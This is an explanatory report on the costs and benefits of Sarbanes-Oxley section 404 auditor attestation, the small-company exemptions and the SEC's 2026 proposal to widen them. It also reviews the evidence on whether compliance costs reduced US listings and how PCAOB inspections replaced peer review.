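### First-year costs, the 2007 standard and the exemption

Larger companies first had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2004. In 2003 the SEC had estimated that management's assessment would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. In early 2005, 217 companies told Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, that the first year had cost them an average of $4.36 million, including the auditor's fee. These companies had average revenues of about $5 billion, so they were much larger than the typical company in the SEC's estimate. But their costs were also 39% higher than the $3.14 million companies had expected in the association's survey the previous summer.

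Some of this was catch-up work by companies that had never documented their controls. Some came from the PCAOB's first standard for control audits, adopted in 2004, which required auditors to evaluate management's assessment process as well as the controls themselves. Many auditors responded by testing large numbers of minor controls.

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced that standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, now called AS 2201. Auditors no longer had to give a separate opinion on management's process. They were to start with the accounts where a serious error was most likely, and they could make more use of work by the company's own internal auditors. The SEC gave managers matching guidance the same year. The SEC staff's 2011 study found that compliance costs fell significantly afterward, and GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) reports a decline since 2004 for companies of all sizes. The new standard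 doesn't explain the whole decline, because companies only have to document their controls from scratch once.

Companies with a public float below $75 million never had to obtain an attestation. The SEC postponed their compliance several times between 2003 and 2009, although they had to begin management assessments in fiscal years ending in or after December 2007. Section 989G of Dodd-Frank then made the exemption from attestation permanent in July 2010. It covered about 5,500 companies, or 61% of all public companies at the time.

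Two later changes widened the exemption. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 exempted "emerging growth companies", meaning newly listed companies below a revenue limit, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a larger float but little revenue, many of them biotechnology firms that had yet to sell a product. The thresholds that still applied in December 2026 are these:

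| Type of company | Public float | Annual revenue | Management assessment, 404(a) | Auditor attestation, 404(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filer | Below $75 million | Any | Yes | No |
| Non-accelerated filer, low revenue | $75 million to under $700 million | Below $100 million | Yes | No |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | At least $100 million | Yes | Yes |
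| Large accelerated filer | At least $700 million | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Emerging growth company, for up to five years | Below $700 million | Below $1.235 billion | Yes | No |

"Accelerated" filers are so called because they have less time to submit their reports. A company that becomes an accelerated filer because its float reaches $75 million generally remains one until its float falls below $60 million, so a small drop in its share price does not change its duties. Separate banking rules require auditor attestation for some banks that the SEC exempts.

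### What attestation costs now

Companies do not publish what they pay for attestation, because auditors charge a single fee for attestation and the financial statement audit. GAO therefore looked at a random sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and $47,000 the year after.

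Companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, and bigger companies pay more for audits anyway. To allow for this, GAO fitted an equation of this form to the 96 companies with revenue:

log(audit fee) = b × log(revenue) + c × (1 if attestation is required, 0 if not) + company effect + year effect + residual

At a given level of revenue, audit fees were 19% higher when a company needed attestation. The difference may not be due to attestation alone, because a company that has just bought a competitor or launched its first product needs more audit work than its revenue would suggest. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

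Earlier estimates of the increase in audit fees vary widely. One study that GAO cites found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies that became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already subject to it. Another, covering 2003 to 2013, found an increase of 8.8%, or about $100,000 a year. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but the very large increases date from the years when the first standard was in force.

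The auditor's fee is only part of the cost. In a survey covering roughly 2007 and 2008, companies reported spending an average of $676,000 on auditors for section 404 as a whole, $434,000 on their own staff, $208,000 on consultants and $83,000 on other items. Much of this cost is fixed, so it is a larger burden for small companies. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 of internal costs. In a 2023 survey, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue reported average internal compliance costs of about $1.8 million, less than 0.02% of their revenue.

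Some companies say costs have gradually risen again. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed PCAOB inspectors for demanding more. PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007 and that they apply it as they always have.

### Companies just above and below $75 million

A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with a float of $74 million, but for years only the larger one had to comply with section 404. If companies just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise alike, any difference in their later accounts should come from the rule. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the cutoff resembles random assignment.

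The problem with the exemption threshold is that managers can keep a company below it by holding down its public float. They can buy back shares, sell shares to insiders instead of the public, or delay a share issue. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found signs that managers did this. Companies below the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings than similar companies that had less to gain from staying small.

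A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 100 companies sit just above the exemption threshold and 100 just below it, ten in each group have bad accounts that they will eventually restate, and attestation has no effect. Five of the companies with bad accounts above the threshold then shrink their float to fall below it and avoid the auditor's scrutiny. Now 5 of the 95 companies above the threshold restate, about 5%, compared with 15 of the 105 below it, about 14%. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that attestation prevented nearly two-thirds of restatements.

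The bias can also make the group below the threshold look better than it should, if the companies that shrink are honest ones with tight budgets. Gao and colleagues' finding on earnings adds another problem, because companies that report low profits to stay small look cautious in their accounting even though an auditor didn't cause that caution.

In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev used each company's float in 2002, before managers had much reason to control it, to predict which companies would have to comply in 2004. He found that compliance raised audit fees substantially. It also made reported earnings more conservative, as companies made fewer accounting choices that increase profit. On balance, complying reduced the market value of small companies, so investors apparently thought the better accounts were worth less than they cost.

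This is the strongest evidence that section 404's costs exceeded its benefits for small companies in its first year, but it has limited bearing on attestation today. In 2004 companies below the size threshold were also exempt from management's assessment, so Iliev measured the combined effect of both halves of section 404, and he did so under the expensive first standard. Conservative earnings can also be inaccurate, because a company can understate its profit.

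A 2007 study by Ivy Zhang, which the SEC summarizes, suggests that the benefit of delaying compliance depended on company size. When the SEC postponed compliance, companies got longer or shorter delays depending on when their fiscal year ended. Among companies below the size threshold, which had a median market value of $22 million, those with longer delays gained 1.3% in value relative to those with shorter ones, or about $290,000 for the median company. Among companies above the threshold, which had a median value of $509 million, there was no significant difference.

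Companies seem to have stopped crowding below $75 million in public float. Dhammika Dharmapala found the crowding mostly between 2003 and 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. Lower costs after 2007 and the other exemptions, which let many companies avoid attestation without staying small, may explain this. But a later study by Ewens, Xiao and Xu, covering 1992 to 2018, found crowding below several float thresholds, with companies borrowing instead of issuing shares.

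### Restatements and early warnings

GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies had restated their accounts more often than others in most years between 2005 and 2011. But exempt companies tend to have smaller finance departments and weaker controls to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that attestation prevented errors.

More recent figures make the comparison harder to interpret. According to the SEC, in a typical recent year about 42% of non-accelerated filers reported a material weakness, against 16% of accelerated filers and 5% of large accelerated filers. But between 2014 and 2016, non-accelerated filers other than emerging growth companies made material restatements at almost the same rate as accelerated filers, 2.5% a year against 2.7%. Many exempt companies have little or no revenue, so they have less to misstate. Emerging growth companies had the highest rate, at 4.0%, but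 they are also young.

Exempt companies are also slow to fix the problems they report. About a quarter of non-accelerated filers reported ineffective controls four years in a row up to 2024, compared with 4% of accelerated filers and 0.4% of large accelerated filers. Attestation may therefore do more to get weaknesses fixed than to get them disclosed. Cost may also explain the gap, since a company with two accountants might not be able to afford the third person it needs to separate their duties.

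Two smaller studies in GAO's review found that an auditor's adverse opinion on controls is a warning sign, but that most serious accounting problems occur without one. Radu and Zanella compared 53 companies that later restated their accounts with 53 that had clean accounts. Auditors had judged controls ineffective at 34% of the restating companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and at about 6% of the others. The remaining 66% of restating companies had received a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. Donelson, Ege and McInnis found that auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28%.

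GAO also examined 100 randomly chosen restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59%). This is weak support for attestation. The sample contains only companies that restated, so it can't show whether exempt companies were more likely to restate. The 14-point gap could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 9.5 points. Companies also reach these conclusions about their controls with hindsight, and a material restatement is itself a sign that the controls failed.

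### Adding up the costs and benefits of exemption

The best-known attempt to put a price on the exemption is Ge, Koester and McVay's *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (2017). They studied small companies from 2007 to 2014, when these companies had to assess their own controls but didn't need an auditor to confirm the result. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. According to the SEC, they estimated the yearly saving at $73,165 per company, so the total covers about 5,300 company-years.

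They compared this with the harm done by companies that reported effective controls when their controls were probably ineffective. These companies did not fix their weaknesses, and their operating performance was lower by a total of $719 million. Their share prices also fell later than they would have if the companies had disclosed the problem, and this delayed fall totaled $935 million.

The two costs should not be added together to get $1,654 million, which would be more than four times the savings. Suppose a share trades at $10 but would trade at $9 if investors knew about the weak controls. If one investor sells it to another for $10 and the price drops to $9 when the news comes out, the buyer has lost a dollar that the seller gained. Someone who held the share throughout ends up with $9 either way. The delay has mostly moved money from buyers to sellers, which is unfair to the buyers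 but doesn't make investors as a group poorer.

A late price fall can do real damage in other ways. A company might sell new shares at the inflated price and waste the money, or investors who expect unpleasant surprises might pay less for all small companies. The $935 million measures neither. Some of it may also be double counting, because share prices reflect expected profits and the fall may partly be investors' estimate of the poor performance already included in the $719 million.

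The estimated $719 million of lost performance exceeds the $388 million of saved audit fees by $331 million. But the savings figure excludes staff time and consultants. If companies also saved about 85% as much on those as on fees, the exemption would break even. In the 2007–2008 survey, companies' other section 404 costs were slightly larger than their auditors' fees, though much of that work falls under section 404(a), which exempt companies must do anyway. The $719 million is also uncertain, because Ge and colleagues had to estimate which companies were misreporting and because bad management may cause both weak controls and poor profits.

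So the study does not show that the exemption cost several times what it saved, and its results can't establish whether there was a net loss. Its finding about who gained and who lost is more reliable. Shareholders of every exempt company saved a little on fees, while the harm fell on shareholders of the few that misreported. An investor in a broad fund shares in both, but someone invested only in a company that misreported has no fee savings from other companies to offset the loss.

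### The 2020 exemption for low-revenue companies

The 2020 change allowed a more direct test because it exempted companies that had already been subject to attestation. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019; revised in 2024 to cover the results) used difference-in-differences to compare companies under the $100 million revenue limit with companies just over it. It found no evidence that the newly exempt companies had more material weaknesses, more misstatements or larger abnormal accruals. Few of those companies kept paying for attestation voluntarily.

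This result deserves more weight than a simple comparison of exempt and nonexempt companies, and it counts against the idea that controls deteriorate sharply once auditors stop giving opinions on them. But the three measures are not equally convincing. The number of reported weaknesses could stay level while controls get worse, because fewer people are looking for them. Abnormal accruals agree poorly with inspectors' findings. Misstatements are the best of the three measures, but they are rare and take years to surface. Among 500 companies, an increase in the yearly rate from 2.7% to 3.7% would mean only five more cases a year.

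Auditors had also examined the companies' controls recently, and good habits may last for a while. A biotechnology firm with no sales also has much simpler accounts than a manufacturer of the same market value. The study supports the SEC's 2020 exemption better than it supports a much larger one.

McCallen and colleagues take the lack of voluntary attestation as a sign that companies do not think it is worth the money. According to the SEC, under 6% of all exempt companies obtained it voluntarily in 2024. Managers know their own costs best, but they have little reason to pay for benefits that go to other people, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. Managers with something to hide have even less reason to pay for attestation.

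### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt every company with a public float below $2 billion from auditor attestation, up from the limits of $75 million and $700 million. Newly listed companies of any size would also be exempt for at least five years. A company's status would change only after its float had been above or below $2 billion for two years in a row.

Under the proposal, about 81% of companies that file US domestic reports would be exempt from auditor attestation. Together they account for 6.5% of the total public float. Most are already exempt, and the proposal would add 1,596 companies, which is about 27% of all filers but nearly 60% of those that now need attestation. Managers would still have to assess their companies' internal controls, and an outside firm would still audit the accounts.

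The SEC argues that raising the line for large companies to $2 billion would restore the original balance. When it set the line at $700 million in 2005, companies above it held nearly 95% of the market's value. Rising share prices have since lifted that share to 98.8%, and a $2 billion line would lower it to 93.5%. The SEC accepts that investors would lose some assurance about controls, but it expects the loss to be small because the newly exempt companies are more established than those exempt today and have more analysts and institutional investors watching them. It also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to list and stay listed, but research on this is divided.

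The SEC estimates savings of about $1.9 billion a year from the whole package, which also relaxes many disclosure rules, and monetized costs of about $74,000 a year for the entire market. That comparison is close to meaningless because the SEC did not put a dollar value on what investors might lose from less reliable or less complete information. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports a Financial Times estimate that audit firms could lose more than $400 million in attestation fees. That is about $250,000 for each newly exempt company, close to GAO's figure.

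In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that many of the companies the proposal would newly exempt are not small. His main example is GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already obtains attestation but would become exempt because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. The proposal would treat it as a newcomer, although it spent decades inside a public company. Georgiev recommends that large companies keep their present status and that big spin-offs get a much shorter grace period. The SEC asked for comments on whether the largest new companies should need attestation sooner.

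Georgiev also rejects the SEC's use of market value. The 6.5% figure would reassure someone who owns the whole market, but securities law is meant to give investors in each company the information they need. He doubts that the SEC has the legal power to go this far. Congress exempted companies that are neither "accelerated" nor "large accelerated" filers and left the SEC to define those terms. The SEC would now abolish the first category and redefine the second, which would exempt most companies from a rule that Congress wrote for public companies in general. Courts sometimes require clear permission from Congress before an agency makes such an important change.

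The research offers the SEC limited support for a change this large. Studies by Iliev and by Ge and colleagues covered very small companies, and one by McCallen and colleagues covered companies with little revenue. None tested what happens when an established business worth $1.5 billion loses its control audit. The SEC admits that much of the evidence dates from the 2000s and that both the costs and the benefits of attestation may be smaller now. The case for exemption has always depended on fixed costs, which are a greater burden for small companies, so it weakens as companies get larger. The chance of finding a serious weakness probably also falls with size, but an undetected error at a larger company can hurt many more people.

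The comment period ended on July 20, 2026, and the SEC had not adopted a final rule by early December. The proposal includes an example, which the law firm Cooley reproduces, in which the new rules take effect on August 1, 2027.

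## Did compliance costs drive companies out of US public markets

The SEC's 2026 proposal relies partly on an argument business groups have made for two decades, that Sarbanes-Oxley made it so expensive to be a public company that many left the stock market or never joined it. The number of US companies on the major exchanges rose from 4,775 in 1975 to a peak of 8,025 in 1996, then fell to 4,102 in 2012, according to *Are There Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 it was 4,315.

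### A decline that began before the law

Listings had been falling for more than five years when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in July 2002. To see how unusual the fall was, Doidge and colleagues predicted how many listed companies the United States should have, using an equation fitted to many countries:

log(listed companies per million people) = b₁ × (legal protection against self-dealing by insiders) + b₂ × log(GDP per person) + year effect + US difference in that year + residual

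They call the shortfall from the predicted number the "listing gap". It first became statistically significant in 1999 and grew from 1,332 companies in 2000 to 2,677 in 2002, 3,874 in 2005 and 7,162 in 2023. Its growth slowed from about 670 companies a year between 2000 and 2002 to about 400 a year between 2002 and 2005, while Sarbanes-Oxley was taking effect.

The timing is more reliable than the size. The equation explains only about half of the variation between countries, and it implies that the United States should have had about 11,500 listed companies in 2023, far more than it ever had.

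The decline began before Sarbanes-Oxley, so the law cannot have started it. The law could still have prolonged the decline, for instance by discouraging new listings after share prices recovered from the crash of 2000–2002. Using a 2024 model, Stanek estimates that the law halved the value of the option to be public. Doidge and colleagues cite this as the opposing view, but reply that the timing is wrong and that the smallest companies were exempt from the most expensive rules for years.

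### Going private and going dark

A company can escape Sarbanes-Oxley in several ways, which people often confuse in this debate. In "going private", a buyer such as a private equity fund acquires all the shares and trading stops. In "going dark", a company stops reporting to the SEC but its shares keep trading, usually through the Pink Sheets, a quotation service for shares that are not on an exchange. A startup can also stay private or sell itself to a larger company.

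A company can go dark if it has fewer than 300 shareholders "of record". A broker that holds shares for thousands of customers counts as one holder, so even a widely owned company may qualify. A company with too many small holders can merge every 1,000 shares into one and pay cash to anyone left with a fraction.

Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and firms' going-private decisions*, used data from 1998 to May 2005 and found that more companies per quarter went private after the law passed. But their count included companies that had "gone dark", whose shares still traded, and without these the increase was no longer statistically significant.

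Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, separated the two groups by going through about 5,000 deregistration filings:

| Year | Went dark | Went private |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28 | 23 |
| 1999 | 29 | 54 |
| 2000 | 14 | 72 |
| 2001 | 43 | 81 |
| 2002 | 65 | 61 |
| 2003 | 183 | 79 |
| 2004 | 122 | 66 |

The number of companies going dark surged after Sarbanes-Oxley, while the number going private did not. After adjusting for share prices, the market for new listings and a time trend, Leuz and colleagues estimated that about ten more companies a month went dark after the law, or roughly 290 over the 29 months to the end of 2004. The monthly numbers rose after the SEC proposed its rules for section 404 in October 2002 and fell after it extended the deadline for small companies in February 2004. This timing makes a coincidence less likely.

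This is good evidence that the law pushed some companies out of SEC reporting, but it explains almost none of the fall in listings. Most of the companies that went dark already traded over the counter (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015, *The U.S. listing gap*), so they were never counted as exchange-listed.

Not every company went dark to save its shareholders money. Share prices fell by about 7.5% on average over the two days beginning with the first news of the decision. Investors may have concluded that the business was in worse shape than they had thought, or that insiders wanted less scrutiny. Leuz and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Companies were more likely to go dark if they were in financial distress, but also if they had few independent directors or had spare cash and little to invest it in. After Sarbanes-Oxley, distress mattered less and spare cash mattered more.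 Few companies that went dark kept publishing information voluntarily, even on their own websites, where it would have cost little. Some insiders were apparently escaping the oversight that Congress had meant to impose, so the number of companies that went dark is a poor measure of wasteful compliance costs.

### A comparison with foreign takeovers

These counts don't show what would have happened without the law, and cheap credit and low share prices also encouraged buyouts at the time. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009) therefore used foreign companies as a comparison group in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. They examined whether public companies bought between 2000 and 2004 went to private or public buyers. A private buyer frees a company from Sarbanes-Oxley, while a public buyer has to bring the company into its own system of controls. If the law was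 a burden, the share of companies bought by private buyers should have risen in the United States but not abroad.

For all companies together, Kamar and colleagues found no such shift. Among small companies, meaning the bottom quarter of each exchange by market value, private buyers' share of acquisitions rose from 40% to 54% in the United States and from 45% to 46% in the 17 other countries. The difference-in-differences is:

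(54 − 40) − (46 − 45) = 13 percentage points

The same calculation gives only 7 points when the comparison is limited to Canada and Western Europe, where the share rose from 53% to 60%. But in regressions that adjusted for industry and stock market conditions, limiting the comparison to those countries made the estimated effect stronger. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

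The whole effect came in the first year. The estimated chance that a small US target would go to a private buyer rose from 0.39 to 0.64 in the year after the law passed, and then the difference from other countries disappeared. The timing is puzzling because the costliest requirement, section 404, had not yet reached small companies. Kamar and colleagues favor the explanation that the companies least suited to the new rules left before the rules took full effect. The SEC's postponements of section 404 may also have helped end the effect. The first came in June 2003, just as the effect faded, and a company that expected relief had less reason to sell.

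Few companies were involved. Acquisitions of small US companies rose from about 21 to 29 a quarter in that first year, and the companies were typically worth less than about $18 million. The study also can't separate the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley from those of other changes that affected only the United States, such as stricter prosecutors and stock exchanges.

Going private did not always free a company from Sarbanes-Oxley. Buyers often financed large deals with publicly traded high-yield bonds, which kept the company subject to SEC reporting. Kamar and colleagues cite a study by Bartlett that found buyers used fewer of these bonds after 2002, except in the largest deals. This suggests some buyers wanted to avoid the law even though it had not prompted the sale.

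### Foreign companies

Foreign companies are a useful test because they can choose another market. *Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) compared companies' choices between US and British exchanges before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. Large companies' choices did not change, but small companies became less likely to pick a US exchange over London's lightly regulated Alternative Investment Market.

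*Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2009) attributed the fall in US cross-listings to changes in the companies themselves, since fewer had the size and growth that usually lead a company to list abroad. Foreign companies listed in New York continued to trade at higher valuations than similar companies from their home countries, while those listed in London did not. This premium should have vanished if Sarbanes-Oxley had destroyed the value of a US listing.

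In a later paper, *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave US Equity Markets?* (2010), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz concluded that the foreign companies that left no longer needed outside money to grow. These companies left in large numbers only after the SEC made it easier to deregister in 2007. That spike is hard to read as evidence about Sarbanes-Oxley, because some companies may have wanted to leave for years, starting either before or after the law passed, but been unable to.

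The results for foreign and American companies agree quite well. The law put off small companies and had little visible effect on large ones.

### Why fewer companies join the market

In *The U.S. listing gap*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2017) attribute 54% of the US listing gap in 2012 to missing new listings and 46% to unusually frequent departures. Mergers explain most of the departures, accounting for 4,957 of the 8,327 companies that left the exchanges between 1997 and 2012. More companies left voluntarily after Sarbanes-Oxley, but still far too few to matter.

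New listings fell just as sharply. An average of 310 companies a year held an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, between 1980 and 2000. From 2001 to 2016 the average was 108, according to Ritter (2017), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*

Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) found very little support for blaming Sarbanes-Oxley for the decline in small IPOs. They argued that small companies now earn more by selling themselves to a large company, which can bring a product to market faster and sell it alongside other products. They also noted that small IPOs did not recover after regulators relaxed the section 404 rules in 2007.

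This explanation has problems too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gone With the Wind* (2013) objects that regulatory costs may be part of the reason small public companies lose money. Doidge and colleagues add that the advantages of size should apply in every country, yet listings rose outside the US. They also note that the share of companies that were listed fell in every size group, not only among small companies.

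Eckbo and Lithell (2022) make a stronger case that mergers were important. When they added back the companies that listed companies had acquired, both the post-1996 decline and the US gap disappeared. On this view, many of the missing companies are now divisions of larger listed companies and still subject to Sarbanes-Oxley. Compliance costs could have encouraged some of these mergers, since a merged company can spread fixed costs over a larger business. But mergers were already unusually common before the law existed.

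Another explanation is that companies no longer need the stock market to raise money. Until 1996, a venture capital or private equity fund could have no more than 100 investors if it wanted to avoid registering like a mutual fund. NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* explains that the National Securities Markets Improvement Act removed the limit that year for funds whose investors were all wealthy individuals or large institutions. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2020) found that this and related changes increased the supply of money to older startups. Founders used their stronger bargaining position to stay private longer.

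This account fits the timing much better than Sarbanes-Oxley does, although Ewens and Farre-Mensa present the 1996 law as one of several factors. It also means regulation may have contributed a good deal to the decline, but by making private companies easier to fund rather than by raising compliance costs.

### Estimating the cost from companies that avoid it

The crowding of companies below size thresholds, which makes it hard to test the effects of section 404, can also reveal what regulation costs. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, used it to estimate the cost of three sets of disclosure and governance rules that apply only above a certain public float. Their method, known as bunching estimation, works roughly like this:

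1. Estimate how many companies would have each size of float if the rule did not exist, using the years before it.
2. Count how many extra companies sit just below the threshold once the rule applies.
3. Work out how far above the threshold those extra companies would otherwise have been.
4. Estimate what the company that came down furthest gave up to avoid the rule. It must have been close to indifferent between shrinking and complying, so its sacrifice roughly equals the cost of complying.

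In a hypothetical example, a rule applies to companies with floats of $75 million or more. Each $1 million band would otherwise contain 20 companies, but under the rule there are 60 in the band just below $75 million and almost none in the two bands above. The 40 extra companies have reduced their floats from as much as $77 million. If a company's owners lose $1 million in value by reducing its float from $77 million, the rule costs about $1 million, or 1.3% of the float.

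Each rule cost companies near its threshold an estimated 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. For the median US public company, the estimated total was 4.3%, ranging from 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how the researchers extended the results to companies far from the thresholds. These large costs include indirect ones not included in audit fees, such as having to publish information that helps a competitor.

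Yet regulatory costs explained only about 7.3% of the decline in IPOs, according to Columbia Business School's summary of the research. Ritter's averages show a drop of roughly 200 IPOs a year, so regulatory costs would account for about 15 of those. IPOs would have continued to decline even without the regulatory costs added since 2000.

Compliance costs affected companies' decisions to go public more than public companies' decisions to go private. A Cato Institute brief on the study suggests this is because companies pay some of these costs upfront and can't recover them by going private.

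The estimates depend on assumptions about how hard it is for a company to hold down its public float, because researchers can't observe that difficulty directly. The method also measures the rules' cost to the people who decide the size of the float. If managers shrink it because they dislike scrutiny, the estimated cost includes that dislike, even when the scrutiny is good for shareholders. The method can't estimate the cost of rules that have no size threshold, and its estimates combine the costs of several rules, not just auditor attestation.

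### Did the JOBS Act bring companies back?

The JOBS Act of 2012 offered a test of the regulatory explanation because it loosened the rules for most companies going public. Besides being exempt from auditor attestation, these companies could submit their plans to the SEC confidentially, gauge large investors' interest before committing to an IPO, and publish fewer years of accounts.

*The JOBS Act and IPO volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) estimated that the law led to 21 additional IPOs a year, a 25% increase, after adjusting for market conditions. Biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies accounted for much of the rise. These companies have the most to lose if competitors learn their plans, and they were especially likely to use the confidential filing and early meetings with investors. This suggests that avoiding a public failed attempt to list mattered more to them than cheaper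 audits. Biotechnology shares were also booming in those years, so it is hard to be sure how much of the rise the law caused.

Later research was less favorable. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the costs of going public*, found that accounting, legal and underwriting fees did not fall for companies eligible for the new rules. Those companies also sold their shares at a larger discount to the first day's closing price, perhaps because investors knew less about them. A company could therefore lose more on the price of its shares than it saved on disclosure.

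Doidge and colleagues credit the JOBS Act with a rise in listings in 2014 but find no lasting effect on the listing gap. The gap was 5,420 companies in 2012 and grew by an average of about 160 a year through 2023. An extra 21 IPOs a year would help but would be far too few to reverse that growth. Listings jumped by 864 between 2019 and 2021, partly because many startups merged with listed shell companies, then fell by 458 over the next two years as many newcomers did badly.

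### How the 2026 debate uses the evidence

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, calls his program "Make IPOs Great Again". The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have long blamed the decline in IPOs partly on unnecessary regulation, particularly auditor attestation (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The research supports their claim that the rules are burdensome, especially for small companies. The 4.3% estimate is high enough that some companies that narrowly decide against listing would probably list if the rules were lighter.

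Opponents point out that regulation explains only a small share of the decline. Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Ho that companies stay private because the SEC has let them raise as much as they need from private investors. He argues that the SEC can't revive IPOs without limiting those private sales. Georgiev calls the evidence that lower compliance costs would produce more public companies "mixed at best".

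Opponents have the stronger argument about the overall decline, but their evidence doesn't show that the proposal would have no effect. A rule can be worth relaxing even if it caused only 7% of a problem, as long as investors lose less than companies save.

The proposal is harder to defend as a way to get more listings. Most of the companies it would newly exempt from attestation are already public, and compliance costs seem to have little influence on whether public companies leave. Most small companies that go public are already exempt, so among future listings the proposal would mainly help the largest. Ro Sokhi of the accounting firm UHY named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as likely beneficiaries. The cost of a controls audit is unlikely to decide whether companies of that size go public.

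## PCAOB inspections and the evidence that they improved audits

Any firm that audits a company registered with the SEC must let PCAOB inspectors examine its files, even if its only client is a small company exempt from the audit of internal controls under section 404(b). Congress created these inspections in 2002 to replace peer review, in which audit firms checked each other. The inspections have produced some of the best evidence on any part of Sarbanes-Oxley, because inspectors reached some auditors years later than others and could not inspect some at all, which allowed researchers to compare inspected auditors with those not yet inspected.

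### Peer review

In 1977, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association, set up peer review for auditors of public companies. Every three years, outside accountants interviewed a firm's staff and read a sample of its working papers, the records an auditor keeps of what it tested and found. They then gave an opinion on the firm's quality control, and the AICPA published it. The opinion could be clean, unmodified but with significant weaknesses, modified for serious weaknesses, or adverse for very serious ones. In one adverse opinion, the reviewers judged five of the six audits they reviewed to be substandard.

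A firm could have the AICPA or an association of accounting firms assemble the review team, or pick another audit firm to do the review. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, and in 914 of them a single audit firm had reviewed another. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and they found no pair that had.

The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw peer review, depended on the firms for its money. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) reports that the board's charter capped its budget at $5.2 million a year. According to the board, the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms proposed the cap. An expert panel had recommended that reviewers treat the board, not the firm under review, as their main client, but the AICPA refused. The profession's disciplinary bodies could not subpoena documents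 or witnesses, and its ethics division usually waited until lawsuits were over before it investigated.

Deloitte peer-reviewed Andersen as the Enron scandal was breaking and gave it a clean opinion. In January 2002 the Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself after the SEC planned a replacement without consulting it. The board acknowledged that many people now saw peer review as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

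Hilary and Lennox found that the opinions were more useful than this suggests. On average, firms' public-company client numbers rose 3.5% in the year after a clean opinion and fell 6.8% in the year after a modified or adverse one. Clients had not moved this way in the year before the opinion, and they reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, so they apparently learned something new from the opinions. But most firms in the sample had one public client or none, and three-quarters had no net change in clients. The result also doesn't show how many bad audits the reviewers missed.

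Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compare peer review with the system that replaced it. The main differences are these:

| | Peer review | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Accountants from other audit firms | PCAOB employees, often former auditors |
| Funding | Dues from audit firms | Mostly fees from public companies |
| Frequency | Every three years | Every year for large firms |
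| Main subject | The firm's quality control | Individual audits and the firm's quality control |
| Public result | An overall opinion on the firm | A list of deficient audits, without client names |
| Penalties | Few and limited | A wide range, with much stronger enforcement powers |

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 issuers, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors tell the firm when they are coming and ask for a list of its public-company audits, the people who worked on them and its quality control procedures. They then choose which audits to review based on the firm's earlier results and on risks, such as a client in a difficult industry or with large operations in certain emerging markets.

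From 2010 to 2013, inspectors looked at an average of about 50 to 67 audits a year at each of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). At a firm on the three-year schedule they looked at three or four. These figures come from DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*

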